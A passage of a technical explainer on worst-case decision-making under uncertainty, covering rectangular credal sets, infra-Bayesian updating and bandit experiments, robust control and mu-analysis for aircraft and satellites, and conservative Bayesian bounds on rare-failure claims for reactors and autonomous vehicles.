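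Rectangularity overstates risk when the worst cases at different steps cannot occur together. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. Its chance of failure is q on the way out and 0.1 − q on the way back, where q depends on the wind and lies between 0 and 0.1. Whatever the wind, the chance of failure over the round trip is at most 10 percent. A rectangular set allows the highest risk on both legs, as if the drone faced a headwind both ways, and the bound rises to 19 percent. The rectangular set is an outer approximation, so its bound is valid, but it is nearly twice as high as necessary. In the 100-step example, rectangularity does not raise the bound, because the same survival probability, 0.99, is the worst at every step.

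Under the stronger form of rectangularity, (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst case may differ for each action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) compares this to an opponent who sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities. Under the weaker form, s-rectangularity, the opponent must choose them before seeing the action. Suppose a robot must take one of two corridors and knows that exactly one is blocked. An s-rectangular set can express this knowledge, and a robot that tosses a coin gets through half the time. An (s,a)-rectangular set must also allow both corridors to be blocked, so the robot's guaranteed chance of getting through is zero. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, notes that weaker independence assumptions make the results less conservative but the problems harder.

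A rectangular set can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that ignores its history can guarantee the reward only half the time, while one that remembers what happened on its first try gets the reward every time after that.

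Suppose the analyst adds mixtures of the transition probabilities to the set. The set then includes a world in which each action leads to the reward half the time, at random, and memory is useless there. These mixtures add new randomness at every step, unlike mixtures of distributions over whole histories, which would not change the worst case. Grand-Clément proves that if a set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, at least one optimal policy ignores history. An agent can therefore improve its guarantee through experience only if its set links what it sees now to what will happen later, and it then needs a rule for updating that set.

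### How updating can undo a plan

The usual rule updates each distribution separately by conditioning it on the evidence. Suppose a spacecraft has a fault that is mechanical with probability 1/3 and otherwise either electrical or in the software, but the split between those two is unknown. An automatic reset will fix a software fault. If the reset fails, the crew has time for one repair, either electrical or mechanical.

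Let e be the probability of an electrical fault, which lies between 0 and 2/3. The probability of a software fault is then 2/3 − e.

- The plan "reset, then electrical repair" succeeds with probability (2/3 − e) + e = 2/3, whatever e is.
- The plan "reset, then mechanical repair" succeeds with probability (2/3 − e) + 1/3 = 1 − e, which may be as low as 1/3.

The maximin rule therefore selects the electrical repair. Suppose the reset then fails, which rules out a software fault. Conditioning each distribution on this evidence puts the probability of an electrical fault between 0 and 2/3, and of a mechanical fault between 1/3 and 1. The rule now selects the mechanical repair. A crew that follows the rule at each stage always makes this switch, so its real guarantee from the start is only 1/3.

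The electrical plan was safe because its two parts compensated for each other. If electrical faults are rare, software faults are common, so the reset usually works. Once the reset has failed, conditioning excludes the cases in which it works, so the reset can no longer compensate for the other part of the plan. Dilation can disrupt plans in a similar way.

Making the set rectangular removes the inconsistency but would lower the guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. A rectangular set would combine any probability that the reset fails with any later probability of a mechanical fault. It would therefore include a case in which the reset is certain to fail and the fault is certain to be mechanical, although the crew knows that the chance of a mechanical fault is 1/3. With this set, the maximin rule would select the mechanical repair from the start and never change its recommendation.

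### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. Their series of posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents it as a way to use imprecise probability when a prior is misspecified. Some proposals for safeguarding advanced AI would use world models of this kind. In an introduction to the theory, adamShimi stresses that its updates do not discard useful information. In the repair example, that information is how likely the reset was to work under each distribution.

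Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out a version for finitely many outcomes. The agent stores each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. This combination, called an a-measure, gives a return f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent judges a policy by its lowest value over the set. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0 for every distribution, so this is the ordinary lower expectation.

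Let L equal 1 for histories that are consistent with an observation and 0 for the rest. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ E_μ[(1 − L) f]).

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The second part adds to the offset the return the agent expected from the histories the observation ruled out. The agent then shifts and rescales all the values together, so that constant returns of 0 and 1 have lower expectations of 0 and 1, respectively. This step does not change the ranking of the actions.

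In the repair example, a cure is worth 1. When the reset fails, each distribution's offset becomes 2/3 − e, the probability it assigns to a software fault. The electrical repair is then worth e + (2/3 − e) = 2/3, and the mechanical repair is worth 1 − e.

| | Electrical repair | Mechanical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value before the reset | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After a failed reset, conditioning each distribution | 0 | 1/3 |
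| After a failed reset, infra-Bayesian update | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The crew now keeps to its plan. If the set contained only one distribution, the offset would add the same amount to both actions and the choice would agree with Bayes' rule.

The 2/3 in the last row is the success rate of the whole plan, including cases in which the reset works. Once the reset has failed, the chance that the electrical repair will work may be zero. Anyone who must state the present danger needs the conditional interval, from 0 to 2/3. Critics of the infra-Bayesian choice could reasonably say that a crew with a failed reset should care only about the faults that remain. But a designer who certified the spacecraft before launch promised a success rate for the plan, and that promise holds only if the crew follows the plan. In a small problem, the designer could get the same result by fixing the whole policy in advance.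 The offset lets an agent work out its choices as it goes, provided it remembers what it would have gained in histories that did not occur.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In their main experiment, one arm pays 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000 units. The reported losses imply that this chance is 1 percent and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

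The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but took the worst case over safe and risky worlds. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world. A greedy agent always chooses the arm that currently looks best.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
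|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The 65 percent is close to what a repeated 1 percent risk would produce. An agent that pulls the trapped arm every round until its first catastrophe has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, chance of a catastrophe within 100 rounds. The agent with the wrong prior still had a catastrophe in 64.5 percent of runs when it used Thompson sampling, which adds some randomness to the choice of arm.

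In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but it had the advantage of not needing that prior. The Bayesian prior that failed, however, was wrong by a factor of 99. The trapped arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world and 0.7 in a safe one, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. A greedy Bayesian would therefore avoid the trapped arm at first if it assigned more than a 4 percent probability to the world being risky.

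Caution reduces the infra-Bayesian agent's reward in the mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm there loses 0.4 units on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It earned about 30 units when 70 were available.

This experiment tests the effect of a badly chosen prior. Every agent's hypotheses included both the safe and the risky worlds, so the experiment does not test an agent whose hypotheses all omit the true process, even though Aryal and colleagues present infra-Bayesianism as an answer to misspecification.

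In another of their tests, the reward probabilities could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, and would have kept choosing it however well the first arm had performed. Classical agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities sometimes chose the first arm and risked getting 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have selected the second arm.

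They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The program handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the state does not change. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, such as with neural networks, to later work. They also say that their regret bounds are still linear, so the average loss per round need not shrink with experience.

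### Learning which credal set is right

An agent can do better if it starts with several hypotheses, each of which is a credal set for every arm, and learns which one is right. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced this problem. In each round, the agent picks an arm, an imagined adversary picks any distribution from that arm's true credal set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. Let V* be the highest lower expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. Regret after T rounds is

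R = T × V* − the expected total reward.

The standard of comparison is therefore an agent that knows the true credal sets but not what the adversary will do.

Realizability remains an assumption, but a weaker one, because a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it.

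Under this definition, regret depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. In the trap bandit, suppose one hypothesis specifies which arm gives more reward but not whether the world is safe. Then V* is 0.3, and an agent that always pulls the worse arm has no regret even in a safe world. If "safe" and "risky" are separate hypotheses, V* in a safe world is 0.7, and an agent with low regret must eventually find the better arm.

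Several algorithms have regret that grows roughly as √T, so four times as many rounds halve the average loss per round. Appel and Kosoy prove such a bound for robust linear bandits, in which linear equations define the credal sets. They also prove one for robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each:

H √(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors.

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With the same limit on rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

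Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave the first efficient algorithm with √T regret, for a class of linear problems in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. No algorithm can improve on √T for this class except by logarithmic factors. Small extensions of the class make the problem intractable.

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes the average outcomes it has seen from different arms.
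2. It scores each arm by the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty. The penalty is large for outcomes unlike those it has seen.
3. It plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates that arm's average outcome after every round.
4. When the average departs far enough from the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

The learner has to choose again only about log T times, and each choice costs about √T in regret.

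This learner is optimistic about arms it has not tried. The penalty gives little weight to unseen bad outcomes, so an untried arm scores well and the learner plays it. This optimism speeds up learning but is dangerous when one bad outcome is catastrophic. A regret bound limits the total loss, which may still include catastrophes during learning.

The trap bandit shows how little such a bound may guarantee. If regret is at most √T for rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most 1,001√T for rewards between −1,000 and 1. An agent that always pulls the trapped arm incurs 9.6 units of regret per round. The bound rules out this behaviour only after about 11,000 rounds, by which time the agent would have suffered more than 100 catastrophes on average.

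## What has robust control shown about designing for the worst case?

Control engineers design the feedback systems that keep aircraft, satellites and other machines stable, and they have long used worst-case guarantees. They have found that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail when the model is wrong by less than 0.1 percent. A guarantee over a set of models can prevent this, but it covers only the kinds of error included in the set. A set chosen without considering how errors arise can also lead engineers to overstate the danger tenfold or more.

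### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A feedback controller measures a system, called the plant, and keeps correcting it. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the designer assumes that the plant follows known linear equations and that disturbances and measurement errors are normally distributed. A Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from the noisy measurements, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into an action. If the model is right, this controller minimizes the expected sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

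A controller that can measure the whole state exactly needs no filter. This simpler design, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), has guaranteed margins, which *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses in an aircraft controller. The loop stays stable if the plant responds to commands with at least half the modelled strength (the gain margin). It also tolerates an unmodelled lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle (the phase margin).

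In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that LQG control has no such guarantee. His counterexample is a plant with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v.

The controller chooses u and measures y, while w and v are random noise. The number m is the actuator's true strength, which the controller assumes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and σ is the intensity of the disturbance w. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop can be stable only if

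m < 1 + 1/(f d).

The gain also has a lower limit. With q and σ both at 1,000, f and d are each about 33.7, so an actuator 0.09 percent stronger than modeled makes the plant unstable. No choice of q and σ raises this margin above 1/16, or 6.25 percent. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) computed the margins for a digital version with the same weights. That loop is stable only if the gain is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

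All the randomness in the LQG model is in w and v. The model treats the equations themselves as exact, so it gives no probability to an actuator strength of 1.001. In this example, assuming a noisier plant to make the controller more cautious reduces the margin, because a larger σ makes d larger. Extra noise does restore the margins if it enters only at the same point as the control action, and a standard repair called loop transfer recovery relies on this.

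*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG problem tolerates some model error, and that the extra cost grows only with the square of the error when the error is small. This is consistent with Doyle's result because the tolerance depends on the problem, so engineers have to check every design. Even the LQR guarantee depends on continuous control. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a discrete-time example in which the gain margin can be arbitrarily small even though the controller measures the full state.

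The problem also appears in real engineering. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designed LQG controllers for the LIGO detectors' alignment system. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin.

### Proving stability for a whole set of plants

Robust control replaces the single plant with a nominal model plus an unknown error of limited size. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, write the set as

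P = (1 + ΔW) P₀,

where P₀ is the nominal plant and W specifies how large the relative error may be at each frequency. Δ can be any stable system that never amplifies a signal. The engineer then rearranges the loop into two blocks that feed each other, with everything known in a block M and everything unknown in Δ.

The small-gain theorem says that the loop is stable if, at every frequency,

(largest amplification by M) × (largest amplification by Δ) < 1.

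To see why, suppose a signal u sustained itself by circulating around the loop, so that u = MΔu. One trip around the loop multiplies the signal's size by a number below 1, so a nonzero u would have to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. Therefore u must be zero. The argument depends only on the size of Δ, so a single calculation covers infinitely many plants.

In one of Dahleh and colleagues' examples, the model may be wrong by 5 percent for slow signals and by as much as 500 percent for very fast ones. The controller has to follow slow signals, up to 1 radian per second. The tracking error is at most 6.7 percent under the nominal model and stays below 7.6 percent for every plant within those error bounds. The worst case is close to the nominal one because the designer requires accurate tracking only at frequencies where the model is accurate.

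### When the set ignores structure

The small-gain test is exact if Δ can be any matrix up to a given size. Packard and Doyle (1992) prove this in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* by constructing an error at the size limit that destabilizes the loop. But in most machines the unknown errors occur in particular places, such as the strength of one actuator and the calibration of one sensor.

Suppose M has rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0), and the only unknowns are two independent gains, δ₁ in the first channel and δ₂ in the second. M amplifies a signal by at most 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. An error of exactly 0.1 can destabilize the loop, but it has to carry a tenth of the signal from M's first output to its second input. M would then multiply that signal by 10 and return it to the first output at its original strength.

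Independent gains create no such cross-connection. A signal has to pass through both gains and both entries of M before it returns, which multiplies it by 10 × δ₂ × 0.1 × δ₁ = δ₁δ₂. The loop fails only if

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δ₁δ₂ = 0,

so at least one gain must have a size of 1 or more. The true tolerance is therefore ten times what the small-gain test allows. If M had rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0), it would be a hundred times as large.

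The structured singular value, written μ, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and destabilizes the loop. In the example, μ is 1, compared with an amplification of 10. Engineers can scale the errors so that the largest plausible one has size 1. The loop is then stable for every plausible error if μ is below 1 at every frequency.

Engineers usually bound μ from above by changing units. Measuring the second channel in units one-tenth as large turns M into a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose amplification is 1, and leaves the two gains as they were. Any such rescaling gives a valid bound, and Packard and Doyle show that the search for the best one is a convex problem. According to Dahleh and colleagues, the best rescaling gives μ exactly for up to three independent complex errors but may overstate it for more. (The cost of computing μ is a separate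 problem.)

In the theory of imprecise probabilities, the unstructured set would be called an outer approximation. More knowledge can tighten the bound further. If an engineer knew that the two gains were real numbers with opposite signs, δ₁δ₂ could never equal 1, so no error of any size would destabilize the loop.

### Clearing aircraft to fly

Before flight tests, aircraft manufacturers must show that a control law is safe across the range of flight conditions and for every plausible error in the model. Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen describe the usual European method in *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*. Engineers pick a grid of flight conditions and, at each one, test every combination of the highest and lowest values of the uncertain quantities.

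Bates and colleagues compared this corner check with μ-analysis on a model of an experimental Harrier jump jet. They tested seven flight conditions from 200 knots down to a hover, with uncertainty about the aircraft's centre of gravity, its moment of inertia and three aerodynamic coefficients. In three of the seven conditions, the worst case was not at a corner. In the worst case at 110 knots, the moment of inertia and the centre of gravity were both near the middle of their ranges. This can happen because a stability margin, unlike the probability of failure in the storm example, need not keep moving in one direction as an uncertain quantity rises.

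The corner check was therefore optimistic, but the study doesn't show that it was dangerously so. At 90 knots, with errors in several control loops at once, the corner check gave a phase margin of 41.2 degrees and μ-analysis gave 37.9, both above the required 30. Some of that gap arose because the study used a slightly stricter, elliptical safety zone for μ-analysis. At 150 knots, changing the shape of the zone moved the phase margin by 3.6 degrees, more than the whole gap at 90 knots. On a separate test for slowly growing instabilities, the two methods agreed almost exactly. μ-analysis had a clearer advantage in computing time. The number of corners doubles with each uncertain quantity, and with more than eight quantities μ-analysis was faster.

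*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) reports on a European project that tried five methods on models of fighter aircraft. Ten flight control specialists from industry assessed the results. They liked that μ-analysis can clear a whole region of parameter values in one test, but said it would have to become less conservative before manufacturers could use it for clearance. μ-analysis also couldn't readily handle requirements about nonlinear behaviour over time.

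The specialists preferred a computer search for bad cases, which works with almost any requirement but may miss the worst case. Choosing flexibility over proof is reasonable for manufacturers who, as Selier and colleagues point out, could already clear control laws successfully and mainly wanted to do so with less effort. The manufacturers also had piloted simulations and flight tests as further checks.

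A robust guarantee may cover only part of a drone's flight. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) computed μ for a drone whose actuators may partly fail. At most design points μ was below 1, which guaranteed stability and performance despite the faults. It was above 1 at several others, including the first two for pitch and for yaw, so the guarantee did not hold there.

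### Controllers that are fragile themselves

Designers usually include plant errors in the uncertainty set but treat the controller's own coefficients as exact. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of controllers from several optimal and robust design methods, including μ, that could become unstable after vanishingly small changes to their coefficients.

In one example, a controller was designed to maximize how far the plant's gain could rise without destabilizing the loop. The loop stayed stable up to 3.5 times the nominal gain, but a 0.08 percent fall in gain destabilized it. Later work found a numerical error in the controller, but correcting it raised the tolerance for a fall to only 0.35 percent.

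Makila objected to the finding in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), arguing that the problem was well known, the examples were poorly chosen and a different optimization criterion would fix it. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) also questioned how Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured fragility, and calculated how far all the coefficients could change at once, each by up to the same percentage, without destabilizing the loop.

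| Controller | Tolerance by the 1997 measure | Tolerance by the 2007 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerance for rising gain | 0.00002% | 0.04% |
| Weighted worst-case design | 1.16% | 4.34% |
| Magnetic suspension, designed with μ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³% | 6.58% |

The magnetic suspension controller has coefficients ranging from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest change that destabilizes it has a length of about 1,180, almost all of it in the smallest coefficient, which would have to change by 80 percent. The 1997 measure divides 1,180 by the length of the whole coefficient vector, about 8 × 10¹⁷, which gives a tiny tolerance. As in the matrix example, the mistake is to ignore which errors are plausible in which place.

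The first controller in the table, however, is fragile by either measure. Moreira and Basilio attribute this to the design goal, which rewarded protection against a rise in gain and ignored a fall. When they redesigned the controller to guard against errors in both directions, it tolerated changes of up to 14.2 percent in every coefficient. The permitted range of gain became 0.75 to 1.50 times nominal, so the redesign gave up most of the protection against a rise. The replies show that robust methods need not produce fragile controllers, but they also confirm that optimizing against one kind of error can remove nearly all protection against another.

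### A worst case that random testing missed

Worst-case analysis can find dangers that random simulation misses, but it doesn't give their probability. Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022) studied both methods in *A new step towards the integration of probabilistic µ ...*, using a model of a satellite with flexible solar panels and sloshing fuel. The model had 17 uncertain quantities, each able to vary by 11 percent. Roos and colleagues measured how strongly a disturbance could affect the satellite's pointing.

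| Method | Largest ratio of pointing error to disturbance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.0101 | |
| 100,000 random samples | 0.0111 | 1,300 seconds |
| μ-analysis | 0.0289 | 9 seconds |

μ-analysis found a combination of uncertainties that made the satellite sensitive to a disturbance at an unexpected frequency. At that frequency, the pointing error was about 15 times as large as for the worst random sample. Based on the random samples alone, the uncertainties had seemed hardly to matter.

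Roos and colleagues then bounded the probability of such a case. Their method, probabilistic μ-analysis, divides the range of parameters into boxes and uses μ to prove that whole boxes are safe or unsafe. Undecided boxes count towards the upper bound. If all 17 quantities are independent and uniformly distributed, there is at most a 0.001 percent probability that performance in the band around that frequency is worse than the nominal limit. At that probability, 100,000 random samples would contain one such case on average, and none 37 percent of the time.

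The bound depends heavily on the assumed distribution. When Roos and colleagues used a normal distribution cut off at the same limits, the bound fell to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ percent for one variance. Halving that variance reduced it about 1,400-fold, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ percent. They conclude that engineers can disregard the worst case if they know the satellite's parameters well enough, but should otherwise improve the controller or measure the parameters better.

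Bai, Tempo and Fu prove in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that the uniform distribution is optimal under two worst-case criteria. This result makes the uniform distribution a principled default, but it is not evidence about how real satellites vary.

### From sets of plants to sets of probabilities

If a proof shows that every plant in a set is stable, the probability of instability is zero under any probability distribution over that set. If engineers can also show that the real plant lies outside the set with probability at most β, the probability of instability is at most β. Robust control supplies the stability proof, but β has to come from other evidence.

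If even one plant in the set fails, the worst case over all distributions is useless, because one of them puts all its probability on that plant. In the satellite example, the upper probability of poor pointing would then be 1. A smaller credal set can give an upper probability between Roos and colleagues' 0.001 percent and 1. For example, if the joint density of the 17 quantities is never more than ten times the uniform density, the upper probability is at most 0.01 percent. But if the analyst allows each quantity's density to be up to twice the uniform density, the joint density can be 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as high. The resulting bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

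Flight control engineers also know their plants unusually well. They have the equations of motion, and wind tunnels and flight tests provide ranges for the uncertain coefficients. Even so, Selier and colleagues say that the required stability margins come from practical experience rather than theory, so engineers may accept small violations after further investigation. Designers of a new kind of system can use the same mathematics, but they lack the experience aircraft engineers use to judge how much margin is enough.

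Distributionally robust control applies distributionally robust optimization to the choice of controller, often by replacing the normal distribution of the noise with an ambiguity set such as a Wasserstein ball. This protects against misjudged disturbances, but not against Doyle's error if the set leaves the actuator strength fixed at 1. It could even make the controller less tolerant of that error. If the worst distribution in the set is the same kind of noise at four times the intensity, the best response to it is the LQG controller for σ = 4,000 instead of 1,000, and the tolerated excess in actuator strength falls from 0.09 to 0.05 percent.

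The gravitational-wave study instead treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. It keeps the LQG objective, which relies on a known noise distribution, and adds a worst-case bound from robust control to secure the stability margins. Its controllers had better phase margins than the pure LQG designs. This approach suits systems where engineers can measure the noise accurately but know the dynamics only within bounds.

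## What has reliability engineering shown about claims of very rare failure?

To show by testing alone that a system's probability of failure is at most 1/n, engineers need about 3n tests without a failure. This soon becomes impractical as n grows, so they usually rely on assumptions as well. They may use prior beliefs about the system, or multiply the failure probabilities of backup channels as though the channels failed independently. Worst-case bounds show how much a claim depends on these assumptions. A strong prior belief can cut the required testing to about a quarter, but two channels that share a weakness can fail together a thousand times as often as independence implies.

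### How much can failure-free testing show?

Engineers call each occasion on which a protection system has to act a demand. Suppose a reactor shutdown system fails with probability p on each demand, independently of the others. It then survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.0001, an engineer needs so many demands that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all only 5 percent of the time:

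n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets the same answer to within one demand. If one failure occurs during testing, the required number of demands rises to about 47,400.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to autonomous vehicles in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous vehicles have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are more common, so the equivalent test without a failure would take only a few million miles.

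In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called this work dated because others have since explored the limits of such calculations. But Kalra and Paddock presented the 275 million miles as a lower bound, since real vehicles do have accidents.

Some developers track how often test vehicles hand control to a human driver, because handovers are far more frequent than crashes and so provide evidence faster. These handovers have become rarer over time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) advises against basing a safety claim on this trend. The count depends on how quickly and correctly the human reacts, and drivers may pay less attention as the vehicle improves. A long downward trend also doesn't show that the latest software update made the vehicle safer.

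### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as the quality of its design and the record of similar systems, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the claim. This is a form of robust Bayesian analysis in which the assessor's stated beliefs define the class of priors.

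Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that p is at most 0.00001, the developers' goal, and wants to be 95 percent confident that p is at most 0.0001, the required target. Write θ for the prior confidence, g for the goal and t for the target. After n failure-free demands, the posterior confidence that p is at most t equals

G / (G + B),

where G is the contribution of values of p up to t, each weighted by its prior probability and its likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ, and B is the contribution of values above t. The worst prior makes G small and B large.

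1. The 90 percent has to lie at or below g. The likelihood falls as p rises, so this part of the prior adds least to G if it all sits at g.
2. The other 10 percent has to lie above g. Any of it between g and t would add to G, so the worst prior puts it all above t.
3. Above t, the likelihood is highest just beyond t, so the 10 percent adds most to B there.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, and the lowest posterior confidence is

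θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ].

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − g)/(1 − t), or about 1.00009. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 successes. The table gives the number of successes needed for other prior beliefs.

| Prior belief | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that p ≤ 0.00001 | 8,300 |
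| 90% confident that p ≤ 0.00005 | 14,900 |
| 90% confident that p ≤ 0.00009 | 74,700 |
| 90% confident that p ≤ 0.0001 | No number is enough |
| 50% confident that p ≤ 0.00001 | 32,700 |
| 10% confident that p ≤ 0.00001 | 57,100 |

If the assessor states only a 90 percent belief that the system meets the target, that confidence stays at 90 percent however many tests succeed. The worst prior puts its weight just on either side of the target, as it did in the earlier robust Bayesian example, where the even chance also stayed the same. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow p to be exactly 0.00001.

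The prior belief is the only reason the test can be shortened from 30,000 demands to 8,300. A system that just misses the target has a 44 percent chance of passing 8,300 demands, compared with 5 percent for 30,000. The shorter test reduces the assessor's doubt from 10 percent to 5 percent, and the claim is unsound if the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence was too high.

### What the method requires of autonomous vehicles

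Zhao and colleagues set the target for a vehicle at the human death rate and the goal at one-hundredth of that rate. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95 percent confident that it meets the target. With 10 percent prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The two methods agree when prior confidence is about 50 percent. For a farm or factory vehicle with a target of one failure per 1,000 miles and a goal ten times stricter, 90 percent prior confidence reduces the requirement from about 3,000 miles to fewer than 1,000.

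The 69 million figure requires the assessor to be 90 percent sure, before road testing, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. The assessor could then base their confidence on the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults, lowered somewhat as a precaution. Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support prior beliefs strong enough for today's targets.

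Developers also keep changing the software. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor believes that version B is no more dangerous. If the assessor is certain of this, version B needs no miles of its own. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent, about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the 69 million needed to test version B from scratch, because a test from scratch starts with 90 percent confidence that version B itself meets its safety goal. Beyond a certain point, further miles with version A increase the number that version B needs, because under the worst prior they make it more likely that version A is nearly perfect and version B is not.

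### What a single failure does

The method becomes much stricter after a failure. A system that almost never fails is unlikely to produce even one failure, so the worst prior now puts the favourable 90 percent at the lowest failure probability the assessor allows, rather than at the goal. The assessor therefore has to set this floor. In the example with a target of 0.0001 and a floor of one in a billion, a single failure raises the total required from 8,300 demands to about 123,000. Without a floor, no number of later successes is enough, because the prior can then give a good system zero probability of failing.

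For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, on the grounds that a tyre or engine can always fail. With one death recorded, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles then requires 3.88 billion miles of driving, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles. No road test could distinguish these floors, but the choice between them changes the required distance by about 1.7 billion miles. In another of their cases, with 43 deaths and a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, their method requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under the uniform prior.

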